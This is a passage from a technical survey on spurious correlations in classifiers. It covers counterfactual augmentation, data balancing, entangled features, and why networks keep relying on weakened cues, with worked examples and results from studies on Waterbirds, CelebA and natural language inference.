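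Both methods can bring the agreement rate to 1/2 without anyone measuring p. A swapped sentence agrees with the stereotype exactly when the original did not, so swapped sentences have q = 1 − p. With both versions in the data, m = 1/2 and

p′ = p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2.

Swapping each sentence with probability one half gives the same result on average without doubling the data, but chance leaves a small imbalance. Among 1,000 sentences, the agreement rate will usually be within three percentage points of 50%.

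All of this assumes the word list is complete. Lu and colleagues left first names alone, so a swapped text could combine "Mary" with "he". The name still indicates the original gender, and the mismatch shows that someone edited the text. Maudslay and colleagues added pairs of names to the list. In Spanish or Hebrew, changing the gender of a noun also requires changing other words, and Zmigrod and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model to work out which ones. No list of this sort covers indirect cues such as a beard or a pregnancy.

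### Rewriting a text so that its label changes

One can also edit the core feature and leave the spurious one alone. Kaushik and colleagues hired people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. The editors had to keep the text coherent and change only what was necessary. In one review, "highly fascinating" became "highly expected". Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents, and the training set contained 1,707 original reviews with one revision of each.

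As with swapped words, a word that the editors leave in place appears equally often with both labels. If a negative review contains "horror", so does its positive revision. This method is useful because nobody has to know which features are spurious, and the editors only need to know what makes a review positive.

A simple linear classifier trained on the original film reviews had treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. When the training data included the revisions, these words no longer predicted the label. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on equal amounts of data, either 3,400 original reviews or 1,700 originals with their revisions, and tested them on other kinds of text. With the revisions, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.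 Training with the revisions gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 such comparisons across five kinds of model. On ordinary film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.5%.

BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so a model could in principle keep the old rule for originals and reverse it for revisions. The gains on Amazon and Yelp reviews, which no one had edited, suggest that this wasn't the main thing the models learned.

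A follow-up study supports the idea that people pick out the right words. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) replaced parts of the original film reviews with random words. A linear classifier's accuracy on Yelp fell by about 29 points when they replaced the passages people had marked as the reason for the label, and rose by 1.5 points when they replaced the remaining text. Human revisions were also more useful than automatic ones. BERT scored 4.9 to 21.5 points higher on Amazon reviews after training on human edits than after training on reviews converted by style-transfer programs.

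The main warning comes from a different task, natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither. In the standard datasets, words such as "not" are spuriously correlated with contradiction, and heavy overlap between the two sentences with entailment. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) examined the human edits that Kaushik's group had collected for this task and found that both correlations had become stronger.

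*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) reports that, among examples with a negation word, the share of contradictions was 0.52 in the original data and 0.66 in the edited data. Among examples with more than 90% overlap, the share of entailments rose from 0.66 to 0.77. As a result, models trained on the edited data were less accurate on examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Joshi and He measured 55.7% accuracy on these examples, compared with 63.3% after training on the same amount of unedited data.

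The likely reason is that inserting "not" is one of the quickest ways to produce a contradiction. The editor then changes the spurious feature along with the label, so the new sample is bias-aligned. By contrast, someone who turns a horror film's bad review into a good one has no reason to change the word "horror". Whether this kind of editing weakens a correlation therefore depends on whether changing the spurious feature is an easy way to change the label. He similarly distinguishes words that have no bearing on the label, such as the title "Titanic" in a review, from words such as "not" that affect the label but do not determine it.

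Human edits can also weaken core features that the editors leave unchanged. For example, when an editor changes "The book is good" to "The book is not good", the word "good" appears once with each label. A simple word-counting classifier then gives "good" no weight, just as it would a spurious feature.

Joshi and He analysed the effect in a linear model and proved that edits can do more harm than good if they cover too little of the core signal. They put the threshold at 77% of the signal's squared strength, but their proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited core features, and including it lowers the threshold to 50%. Their experiments support this result. A model trained on pairs in which people had only inserted words scored 79.3% on new pairs of that kind but 67.8% on pairs in which people had replaced words. A model trained on unedited data scored 75.2% on the pairs with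 replaced words.

With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on a separate inference dataset rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. Adding more edited data of the same sort helped much less, and beyond about 2,000 examples unedited data worked better. The edits also didn't help RoBERTa, a stronger model that was pretrained on more text than BERT. It scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with unedited data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reached much the same conclusion about human edits for this task.

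Film reviews may have avoided this problem partly because they are long and so offer many places to change the sentiment. Two people who edited the same review mostly changed different parts, with an average overlap of about 25%.

### Generated edits

Language models and image generators can make such changes far more cheaply than people can. Given a sample and a description of the change, they produce a complete new text or image, which avoids rough outlines and allows larger and more varied edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), training on machine-written revisions of film reviews that went beyond minimal edits improved accuracy on most other kinds of review text more than training on human revisions did.

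*CREST* (2023) reports that generated revisions equal to 4% of a film-review dataset improved accuracy on every outside test set, but that accuracy on those sets began to fall when the proportion reached 85%.

Generators also make mistakes. Human checkers found wrong labels among the automatically made image and caption pairs in *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), yet removing those pairs barely changed training results. Such errors probably do little damage when they are unrelated to the spurious feature. They would do more if an image generator, prompted to put a duck on a lawn, kept adding a pond. If someone tries to randomise every background but the original kind survives in one image in five, regardless of label, those images count as unaltered, and at p = 0.95 a correlation of 0.18 between background and label remains.

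### When nobody has labelled the feature

Random pasting only requires a way to separate the bird from the background; nobody needs to know whether the background shows water or land. When there is no way to separate them, the usual approach is to infer the spurious feature from the behaviour of a trained network.

Kim, Lee and Choo, in *BiaSwap*, assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core one. They first train a deliberately biased classifier, using a loss that gives extra weight to images it already finds easy. Each training image then gets a score,

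|correct − confidence|,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 98% confidence scores 0.02, and a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.90. Images that score above the average count as bias-conflicting and the rest as bias-aligned.

A second network, a swapping autoencoder, encodes each image as two sets of numbers, one for its content and one for its style, and can draw a new image from any combination of the two. Kim and colleagues combine the content of an aligned image with the style of a conflicting one. To make the network transfer the spurious feature in particular, they compare styles mainly in the regions that the biased classifier relied on. The resulting images join the original training set. (A classifier can do something similar without drawing images, by splitting its internal representation into a core part and a spurious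 part and exchanging the spurious parts between samples.)

The procedure depends on the assumption about easy features. A blurred photograph of a duck on a pond may get a high score because the duck is hard to see. The procedure would then count it as conflicting even though it has the usual background. Style can also include core features, such as the texture of feathers.

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, recombine parts of real images instead:

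1. They train a classifier in the ordinary way and select the images with the lowest loss, most of which are bias-aligned.
2. For each of these, they compute how much each pixel contributed to the prediction, and hide the least important pixels in steps of 20% until the loss rises sharply. This divides the image into a part that the classifier relied on and a remainder.
3. They put the core part of one image onto the remainder of an image from another class, fill any gaps with the average colour and keep the first image's label.
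4. They retrain the classifier's final layer on the original and combined images.

Placing a waterbird from a lake photograph into the forest of a landbird photograph makes an opposed sample. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% to 92.3%, the same as for a method that retrains the final layer on data balanced using background labels.

Step 3 is the weak point because the part that the classifier relied on may be the core feature or the spurious one. It was mostly the bird in Waterbirds and mostly the handwritten digit in stacked pictures like those described earlier. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues tried both assumptions and kept the one with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation images, so they still needed feature labels for those images. The wrong assumption would produce a landbird on water labelled "waterbird", which would teach the classifier to follow the background.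 High-loss images cause similar errors because the classifier more often relies on their irrelevant parts.

Cutting and pasting also cannot separate a spurious property from the object that has it. In photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, the label was also correlated with the volume of the hair, which a mask cannot remove without removing the hair itself. On these photographs, the method reached 81.9% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 88.3% for retraining with group labels.

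If the training data come from several sources, such as different hospitals, the source labels can help in choosing edits. Ilse and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise an image's source, repeated this with each edit on their list, and selected the edits that made the source hardest to recognise. For the coloured digits, this method selected changes to hue and position. It detects only features that differ between sources, and it doesn't check whether an edit damages the core feature.

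Small errors in inferred labels can leave a lot of correlation behind, because conflicting samples are rare. If a dataset has 950 aligned images and 50 conflicting ones, and the inference is wrong for a random 5% of each group, about 95 images are marked as conflicting, and half of them are really aligned. Joint balancing that gives the two inferred groups equal weight then lowers the agreement rate only from 0.95 to 0.75, which leaves a correlation of 0.50. Even with an error rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.16 remains.

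## When the best predictor on randomised data ignores the feature

If half of all waterbirds and half of all landbirds appear on water, the background alone gives no information about which kind of bird is present. The formulas above also imply that at p′ = 1/2 the background stops mattering even when the bird is visible. This stronger result holds only if bird and background affect separate parts of the image. When part of the image depends on both, even an ideal predictor, trained perfectly on unlimited balanced data, may keep using the background.

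### How independent features become dependent again

Suppose a faulty camera records only one colour for each photograph. The colour is blue if the bird is a waterbird, the background is water, or both, and red otherwise. In balanced data, the four combinations of bird and background are equally common.

| Bird | Background | Colour | Ideal probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | Red | 0 |
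| Landbird | Water | Blue | 2/3 |
| Waterbird | Land | Blue | 2/3 |
| Waterbird | Water | Blue | 2/3 |

Two of the three blue combinations contain a waterbird, so the probability of a waterbird is 2/3. Moving a landbird from land to water therefore raises the prediction from 0 to 2/3, although the background alone doesn't predict the label. Schrouff and colleagues calculate that the average prediction in this case is 2/3 on water and 1/3 on land. A classifier that picks the more likely label gets every landbird on water wrong.

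This happens because the colour depends on both the bird and the background. A blue photograph taken on land must show a waterbird, but one taken on water shows a waterbird only half the time. In symbols, Y ⊥ Z (the label is independent of the spurious feature) does not imply Y ⊥ Z | X (they are still independent given the input). Real images can also contain such mixtures. In an example from the same paper, the colour of a bear's fur depends on both the kind of bear and where it lives.

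### Two sufficient conditions

Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into three parts. The core part has causal links to the label but not to the spurious feature, the spurious part has links to the feature but not to the label, and the entangled part has links to both. They then consider jointly balanced data and prove that the ideal predictor ignores the feature if two conditions hold:

1. In the balanced data, the core part carries all the information that the input contains about the label.
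2. Among samples with the same label, the core part is independent of the feature.

The first condition means that the prediction depends only on the core part. The second means that the core part of waterbirds looks the same on land as on water. If waterbirds on land become more common, the mixture of core parts and labels doesn't change, so the model's average loss stays the same. No other predictor does better across all possible relationships between label and feature.

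The second condition can fail even when the first holds. For example, if photographers stand farther from waterbirds on land, those birds are harder to recognise, and a model that ignores backgrounds will still lose accuracy when such photographs become more common.

The proof assumes that only the frequency of each feature value within each label changes between training and use. The share of each label must stay fixed, and so must the appearance of examples with each combination of label and feature value. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so training on a dataset that violates them may still produce a good model.

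### Four causal graphs

Schrouff and colleagues built four tasks with different causal structures to see when balancing works. In three of them, the network sorts handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest. The fourth is the Amazon review task described earlier, with altered spellings as the cue.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy with cue unrelated to label | Worst group |
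|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, coloured noise | Unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, coloured noise | Jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, altered spelling | Balanced labels only | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, altered spelling | Jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits, second cue | Jointly balanced on colour | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, entangled colour | Jointly balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

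In the simple digit task, red or blue noise covers the top of each image. A hidden common cause links colour and label, so 95% of the low digits have red noise, compared with 10% of the high ones. Both conditions hold because the label determines the digit and the feature determines the noise. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. After balancing, a probe could no longer predict the colour from the network's upper layers. Its accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

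The review task reverses the causal direction, because the text influences whether readers find it helpful. A hidden cause influences both their votes and the spelling. Joint balancing lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 65.8% to 57.4%. Much of this drop probably comes from losing the spelling cue, because the jointly balanced model did slightly better on reviews where spelling was unrelated to the label (58.3% compared with 55.8%). The task still violates the second condition, which has consequences described below.

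In the third task, each image also has a green cross at the top left or top right. The cross is on one side for 80% of the low digits and on the other for 90% of the high ones. The cross still predicts the label after colour is balanced against it, so the core part doesn't carry all the information about the label. On test images where neither cue was related to the label, the worst group scored 55.5%.

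The last task uses the same OR rule as the faulty camera. In training, the noise is blue if the digit is labelled high, or the hidden feature equals 1, or both. In the test images, the colour depends only on the hidden feature. The worst group scored exactly zero. Better training would not have helped, as a short calculation shows.

The digit matches the label 98% of the time in these data, but a red image never has the label "high" in training. An ideal predictor therefore answers "low" for every red image, whatever the digit. On the test images it would get all of the red images labelled "low" right, none of the red images labelled "high" and 98% of the blue ones, for an overall accuracy of 74%. The actual network got 67.2%.

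### Resampling does not cut a causal link

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing does not always act as if it removed the influence that links label and feature, though they agree that it does in the simple digit task. Resampling changes which samples are in the dataset, and this can create new dependences. People often describe balancing as if it removed that influence. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025), for example, presents subsampling the training data as a way to imitate a perfect intervention on the spurious feature.

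In an invented set of reviews, half come from a website with British spelling and half from one with American spelling. Half the reviews on each site are detailed. Readers vote more generously on the British site, where they mark 90% of detailed reviews and 50% of brief ones as helpful, compared with 50% and 10% on the American site. Spelling therefore predicts the helpfulness label but is unrelated to how detailed a review is.

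Balancing these data means giving more weight to unhelpful British reviews. Five out of six of those are brief, so brief reviews become more common among the British ones. Helpful American reviews also gain weight, and five out of six of those are detailed, so detailed reviews become more common among the American ones. After balancing, 40% of British reviews are detailed, compared with 60% of American ones.

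| Probability of "helpful" | Original data | After resampling | Spelling assigned by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, British | 90% | 79% | 70% |
| Detailed, American | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Brief, British | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Brief, American | 10% | 21% | 30% |

Spelling and label are independent in both of the last two columns, but the ideal predictor on the resampled data still changes its output by 9 points when a review's spelling changes. If an editor instead rewrites the spelling of every review at random, the hidden cause no longer influences the spelling, and the ideal predictor ignores spelling. Editing the feature can therefore remove reliance that remains after resampling existing data.

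Schrouff and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with the same structure. Resampling made the label and the feature independent, as intended, but it also created a dependence between the feature and the core part that was far too strong to be due to chance.

This can undermine an independence penalty applied after balancing, which adds to a model's loss whenever its outputs are distributed differently for different values of the feature. Suppose a model looks only at the level of detail, scoring detailed reviews 70% and brief ones 30%. In the original reviews it incurs no penalty, because detail and spelling are unrelated. After resampling, it would give British reviews an average score of 46% and American ones 54%. The penalty would then push it to discard useful information about the text, even though it ignores spelling.

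In Schrouff and colleagues' experiments on Amazon reviews, moderate penalties made accuracy vary less across test sets when the models were trained on the original data, but more when they were trained on balanced data. At similar penalty strengths, the models trained on balanced data were also less accurate overall.

For the digit tasks, where the label determines the digit, the suitable penalty instead compares outputs within each label, which remains valid after balancing. This penalty made little difference in the simple task but greatly improved worst-group accuracy in the entangled one, presumably because it stopped the network from using the colour. In the task with the green cross, it reduced worst-group accuracy to the level of guessing. The cross was related to both colour and label, and the network probably relied on the cross alone.

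### Working backwards from a failure

People seldom know the causal graph outside a constructed task. Schrouff and colleagues therefore tried to infer what was going wrong from the results of several remedies. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. About half the women in the dataset are blond, compared with about 7% of the men.

Training on a balanced subset of 4,096 photographs raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9% on balanced test photographs, possibly because the network had learned poor general-purpose features. Pretraining it on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% but hardly changed the difference in its outputs between men and women with the same hair colour.

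They then trained on the original data with a penalty that compared outputs within each label. If the features were entangled, the model should have been able to reach similar accuracy across groups, as in the digit task, but if there was another confounder, its worst-group accuracy should have been poor. The worst group scored 14.6%, which points to another confounder. This diagnosis is tentative because results varied widely between training runs, the test set had only 400 photographs, and none of the other labelled attributes correlated strongly with hair colour after balancing.

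### Learning a representation that stays independent

For entangled features, Puli and colleagues propose a method called nuisance-randomised distillation, which has two steps. The first produces nuisance-randomised data, by the reweighting or generation described earlier. The second trains a network to compute a representation r(X), a summary of the input, that is as informative as possible about the label while satisfying

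Y ⊥ Z | r(X).

In words, once we know the summary, learning the value of the spurious feature must give us no more information about the label. The raw input fails this test in the OR task, because knowing the background changes what we can infer about the bird from a blue photograph. If the input contains only the colour, the only summary that passes is a constant, and the model can only guess. When the digit is visible too, a summary containing only the digit passes, and a predictor based on it would be right 98% of the time in every group.

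Puli and colleagues prove that a predictor built on any summary that passes does at least as well as one that ignores the input, however label and feature are related in the test data. They measure performance by the probabilities a model gives to the true labels, rather than by accuracy. Among the summaries that pass, the one most informative about the label in the randomised data performs best, whatever that relationship is.

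A numerical example shows how a network could separate an entangled feature without discarding everything that contains it. Let the input consist of two numbers,

x₁ = y − z + noise and x₂ = y + z + noise,

where y is the label and z the spurious feature. Neither number is free of z, but their sum is, because the z terms cancel. In the test that Puli's group ran, the noise in x₁ was large and the noise in x₂ tiny. A predictor trained on randomised data would rely heavily on x₂, because it is so much more precise. By a rough calculation, it would be right slightly less than half the time once the relationship between y and z was reversed.

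An ordinary network scored 39% on the reversed test data. The two-step method scored 58%, close to the 62% achieved by the best possible predictor based on the sum.

In practice, the second step adds a penalty based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A second network, the critic, estimates how much the label and the summary together reveal about the spurious feature, and the main network is trained to keep this amount low. If the penalty covers only the dependence between the label and the feature given the summary, training can get stuck on a summary of the background alone. Such a summary has no penalty, and adding a little information about the bird initially raises the penalty more than it improves the prediction.

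Puli and colleagues also tested the method on images, always with the relationship between label and feature reversed at test time:

| Task | Ordinary training | Two-step method, reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 66% | 83% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 37% | 61% |

On the coloured digits, the highest accuracy possible without using colour is 75%. On Waterbirds, a network trained on data with balanced backgrounds reached 90%. These comparisons are with ordinary training, so they show the combined effect of the two steps. Generating new images worked less well than reweighting. It gave 68% on the digits and 41% on the X-rays, and on Waterbirds the resulting classifiers were no better than guessing.

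The method needs some information about the spurious feature during training, but not a label for each background. For Waterbirds, it used the border of the photograph as a proxy for the background. For the X-rays, it used the outer edge of the image, which shows no lung tissue but carries traces of the hospital and scanner.

Some such knowledge is necessary. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* that for any learning algorithm that sees only inputs and labels, there is a problem where it does no better than guessing on at least one test set, even though a predictor trained on nuisance-randomised data would be right 90% of the time on every test set. The proof constructs two problems that produce identical training data but require incompatible predictions, so an algorithm that sees only that data cannot tell which problem it faces.

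The practical benefit of separating features also depends on how biased the data are. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared methods that aim to separate the core and spurious parts of a representation. On artificial digit images, these methods did not substantially improve on ordinary training when the cue accompanied the label up to 85% of the time. At 95%, most improved the ranking of test images by roughly 5 to 10 points on a test set where the link between cue and label was reversed.

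### Features that are needed but not sufficient

In language, a good model should often use the feature, although the discussion so far assumes that it should ignore it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label.

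An irrelevant word, such as a film title or a director's name in a review, has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. The word "not" often has a low probability of sufficiency but a high probability of necessity, because removing it from "the differential will not grow" can turn a contradiction into something else. A model has to use such a word together with the rest of the text.

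The clearest case is a task with artificial sequences, where the label is 1 if exactly one of two statements is true: the first two symbols match, or the symbol 2 appears somewhere. If each statement is true half the time, independently of the other, neither predicts the label on its own, but together they determine it. Randomising the symbol 2 would make it independent of the label, but the best predictor would still have to use it, so low reliance on it would be a sign of failure.

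Joshi and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature in real text, using the natural language inference task described earlier. The irrelevant feature was two exclamation marks, and the needed feature was word overlap between the two sentences. They balanced the labels within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other.

When the feature was exclamation marks, accuracy was similar in both groups. When it was word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the second sentence followed from the first. The two kinds of pairs require different knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" requires knowing synonyms, while concluding that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires knowing facts about the world. Balancing the data removes the statistical shortcut but doesn't give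 the model this knowledge.

Erasing a needed feature directly reduces accuracy. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly removed the directions in a model's internal representation from which a linear probe could predict the feature. Accuracy barely changed when they erased the exclamation marks, but erasing word overlap caused a large drop on the hardest group, high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first.

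Balancing also affected the model's internal representation of the two features differently. On a measure of how easily a probe can read a feature, the score for exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2 after subsampling, while the score for word overlap barely changed (3.6 compared with 3.5). Finding a needed feature inside a balanced model is therefore not evidence that balancing failed.

Reliance on such features is also harder to test, because changing the feature can change the correct answer. Testers instead collect examples that share the feature but have different labels, and the results depend on what else varies. On high-overlap pairs without entailment, the language model RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% in HANS, a purpose-built test, and 93.6% on pairs from an ordinary dataset. HANS contains many constructions that are rare in ordinary training data, such as certain passives, so some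 of its low scores may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

### Several spurious features at once

The digit task with the green cross showed that balancing one feature can leave another in place. Balancing can also make the other feature more harmful. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* using UrbanCars, the dataset of cars whose spurious features are the background and a nearby object. For each type of car, each feature has its usual value in 95% of the training images, independently of the other.

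The table shows the results of subsampling the data using labels for neither feature, one feature or both. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with accuracy on test data like the training set.

| Balanced feature | Accuracy on similar data | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
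| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing on background removed the drop for unusual backgrounds but more than tripled the drop for unusual objects. Balancing on object removed the drop for unusual objects but nearly quadrupled the drop for unusual backgrounds.

Part of this increase would occur even with an ideal predictor. Under the log-odds formula given earlier, balancing one of two conditionally independent features leaves the evidence from the other unchanged. But in the original data, a usual background can compensate for a misleading object. Once the background is uninformative, it no longer can, so the predictor makes more errors even though it gives the object the same weight.

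The results for background balancing fit this explanation fairly well. In the ordinary network, an unusual object lowered accuracy by about 11 points when the background was usual and 54 when the background was also unusual. After background balancing, it lowered accuracy by about 37 points in either case, and accuracy with both features unusual improved considerably. The results for object balancing suggest a real increase in reliance on the background. An unusual background lowered accuracy by about 15 or 58 points in the ordinary network, depending on the object, and by 60 or 65 after object balancing.

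A small linear example in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows how such an increase can arise. Suppose the only training example has one core feature and two spurious features, all equal to 1, and the model must output 2. The solution with the smallest weights gives each feature a weight of 2/3. If the experimenter removes one spurious feature, the remaining two features each get a weight of 1, so reliance on the other spurious feature rises by half. This happens because the data do not determine the weights, so the increase can fade as more varied examples are added.

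Balancing both features avoids the problem but can require discarding most of the data. With two features at 95%, only 0.25% of each class has both unusual values, so cutting every group to that size keeps 1% of the images. This probably explains much of the fall in ordinary accuracy to 71.1%. Li and colleagues also tested a method that used labels for both features without discarding images. It kept accuracy at 89.0% and nearly eliminated all three drops.

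Randomising one feature of an image can make a model rely more on another. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons contain a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks have learned to associate the two. Adding a watermark to every test image lowered the accuracy of one standard network from 76.1% to 49.4%. When Li and colleagues randomised textures by redrawing training images in different artistic styles, reliance on texture fell, but adding a watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before. Redrawing had left the watermark visible, or even made it stand out more.

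To fix this, they trained a separate final layer for each kind of edit, and another classifier that sets the weight given to each layer. On UrbanCars this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points while keeping ordinary accuracy at 96.7%. The method requires knowing which features to edit, but not labelling their values in each image.

### When the feature carries real information

Whether a model should ignore a feature depends on what that feature says about the label in use, once the core features are known. If it says nothing, reliance can only add error. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) expresses this as an equation. Let h be the model's output and h̄ the same output averaged over the spurious feature. The expected squared error is then

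E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The last term is the error that reliance adds. Suppose that spelling in the invented reviews becomes random when the model is used. The ideal predictor for the original data changes its output by 40 points with the spelling, which adds 0.04 to the squared error. After resampling, the output changes by 9 points, which adds only about 0.002, so the remaining reliance doesn't matter much in this example.

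The equation no longer applies if the feature still helps predict the label when the model is used. When the bird is blurred and the correlation with the background persists, a predictor that ignores backgrounds is less accurate than one that uses them (85% against 95% in the earlier calculation). *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, similarly, some dependence on the spurious feature can lower a regression model's error on test data that share the training correlation.

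Khani and Liang found that removing a feature can reduce accuracy even when the core features determine the label perfectly. The cause is limited data. Suppose the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so it contains no information about how z₂ affects y.

Without s, the solution with the smallest weights is 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With s, it is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. This is closer to the true rule when α is between 0 and 4, and further from it when α is outside that range. The spurious feature adds no information that the core features lack, but it changes the model's guess about the weight on z₂, which the data don't determine.

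They also proved that balancing offers no guarantee in this setting. Even when the label and feature are independent in both training and test data, dropping the feature can raise or lower the error, depending on how the core features vary.

The effect on individual groups can be much larger than the average effect. In one experiment, small networks trained on 1,000 photographs predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. One version received only the photograph, and the other also received a label for whether the person wore earrings.

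| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings label | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the label lowered performance by one point on average. Performance rose for people who wore only one of the two and fell for those who wore both or neither, so whether this is an improvement depends on which errors matter most.

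More data can reduce the loss of accuracy. In an experiment with pairs of digits, the difference between the two versions shrank as Khani and Liang added training images. They also used unlabelled photographs. A model with access to the earrings label predicted whether each person wore lipstick, and a second model learned from those predictions without seeing the earrings label. The second model recovered most of the lost average accuracy, reaching 83.2%, and still scored 58.7% on people who wore only earrings.

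The same procedure helped less with toxic comments, where the spurious features were identity words such as "gay" or "Chinese". Some comments are insulting towards one group but not another, so a model sometimes needs the identity word to classify them correctly. Other labels reflected the annotators' prejudices, such as a "toxic" label on a statement that a user is gay. In such data, the same word can carry both real information and a bias that the model should ignore.

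## Why a network can keep using a weakened feature

If the bird always gives the right label, an ideal predictor, trained to completion on unlimited data, ignores the background as soon as the data contain any images in which the bird and background conflict. A real network starts from random weights and trains on limited images for a limited time, and it often keeps using the background. This is partly because of the order in which networks learn features, and partly because they usually have few conflicting images to learn from.

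### Which feature starts faster

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) calculated how quickly each feature begins to affect the output. They give the core feature a strength b_c and the spurious feature a strength b_s, which measure how much an improvement on one image carries over to other images with the same feature value. In a linear classifier, strength is the square of the feature's size, so a feature with values of ±2 is four times as strong as one with values of ±1.

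The initial speeds are:

- core feature: b_c/2
- spurious feature: b_s(2p − 1)/2

Every image pushes the weight on the bird in the same direction. Aligned images raise the weight on the background and conflicting images lower it, so the net push is only p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Mixing in randomised samples multiplies this factor by 1 − m, so the core feature starts faster when

b_c > b_s(1 − m)(2p − 1).

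If the background is four times as strong as the bird and p = 0.95, the network initially learns the bird faster than the background only when m > 0.722. With opposed samples, any share between 0.342 and 0.605 is enough. Above 0.605, the network initially learns the reversed background faster than the bird.

These numbers are illustrative, and the factor of four is invented. The formula describes only the very start of training and assumes an extremely wide network with separate parts for the two features, and equal strengths in every image. In a second version, Fazla and Hashemi let the strengths vary. A conflicting image with a clear bird and a nondescript background can then improve from the first step, while other conflicting images get worse.

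When the network initially learns the background faster, its output on a typical conflicting image first moves towards the wrong label. The loss on that image rises above 0.693, the loss of a model that gives both labels equal probability, while the loss on aligned images falls immediately. Fazla and Hashemi saw a similar order in a network trained on Waterbirds. They gave it the bird alone or the background alone at several points in training, and its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

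Their remedy is to train on a small, selected part of the data. Much as Kim and colleagues do, they first train a deliberately biased network to learn mainly the background. They then train a second network on what the first doesn't explain. The losses of the two networks separately measure how hard the background and the bird are to learn. They first select images whose background doesn't suggest the right label, then choose the rest based on how hard the bird is to learn.

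An ordinary network trained on a tenth of Waterbirds chosen in this way reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.2% for one trained on all the images with equal class weights. Training on a random tenth gave 62.2%. A random tenth with equal groups did about as well as this method, at 92.7%, but selecting it requires background labels, which this method doesn't need.

### Too few conflicting images to include the hard ones

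Training can fail to correct a slow start for the core feature, even when that feature always gives the right label and a linear classifier can read it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two causes in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

Geometric skew concerns the classifier that training eventually approaches. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers (called the logistic loss when there are two classes), keeps falling as margins grow, even after the model classifies every training image correctly. Given enough time, a linear classifier trained on data it can separate therefore approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1. The size of the weights here is the square root of the sum of their squares.

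Suppose that a clear bird has a core value of ±1 and a blurred one only ±0.2, and that one photograph in 200 is blurred, whatever its background. Among 1,000 photographs with p = 0.95, the 950 aligned ones almost certainly include a blurred bird. The 50 conflicting ones have a 78% chance of including none. In that case the classifier a·c + b·s has to satisfy

- 0.2a + b ≥ 1 for a blurred bird on its usual background
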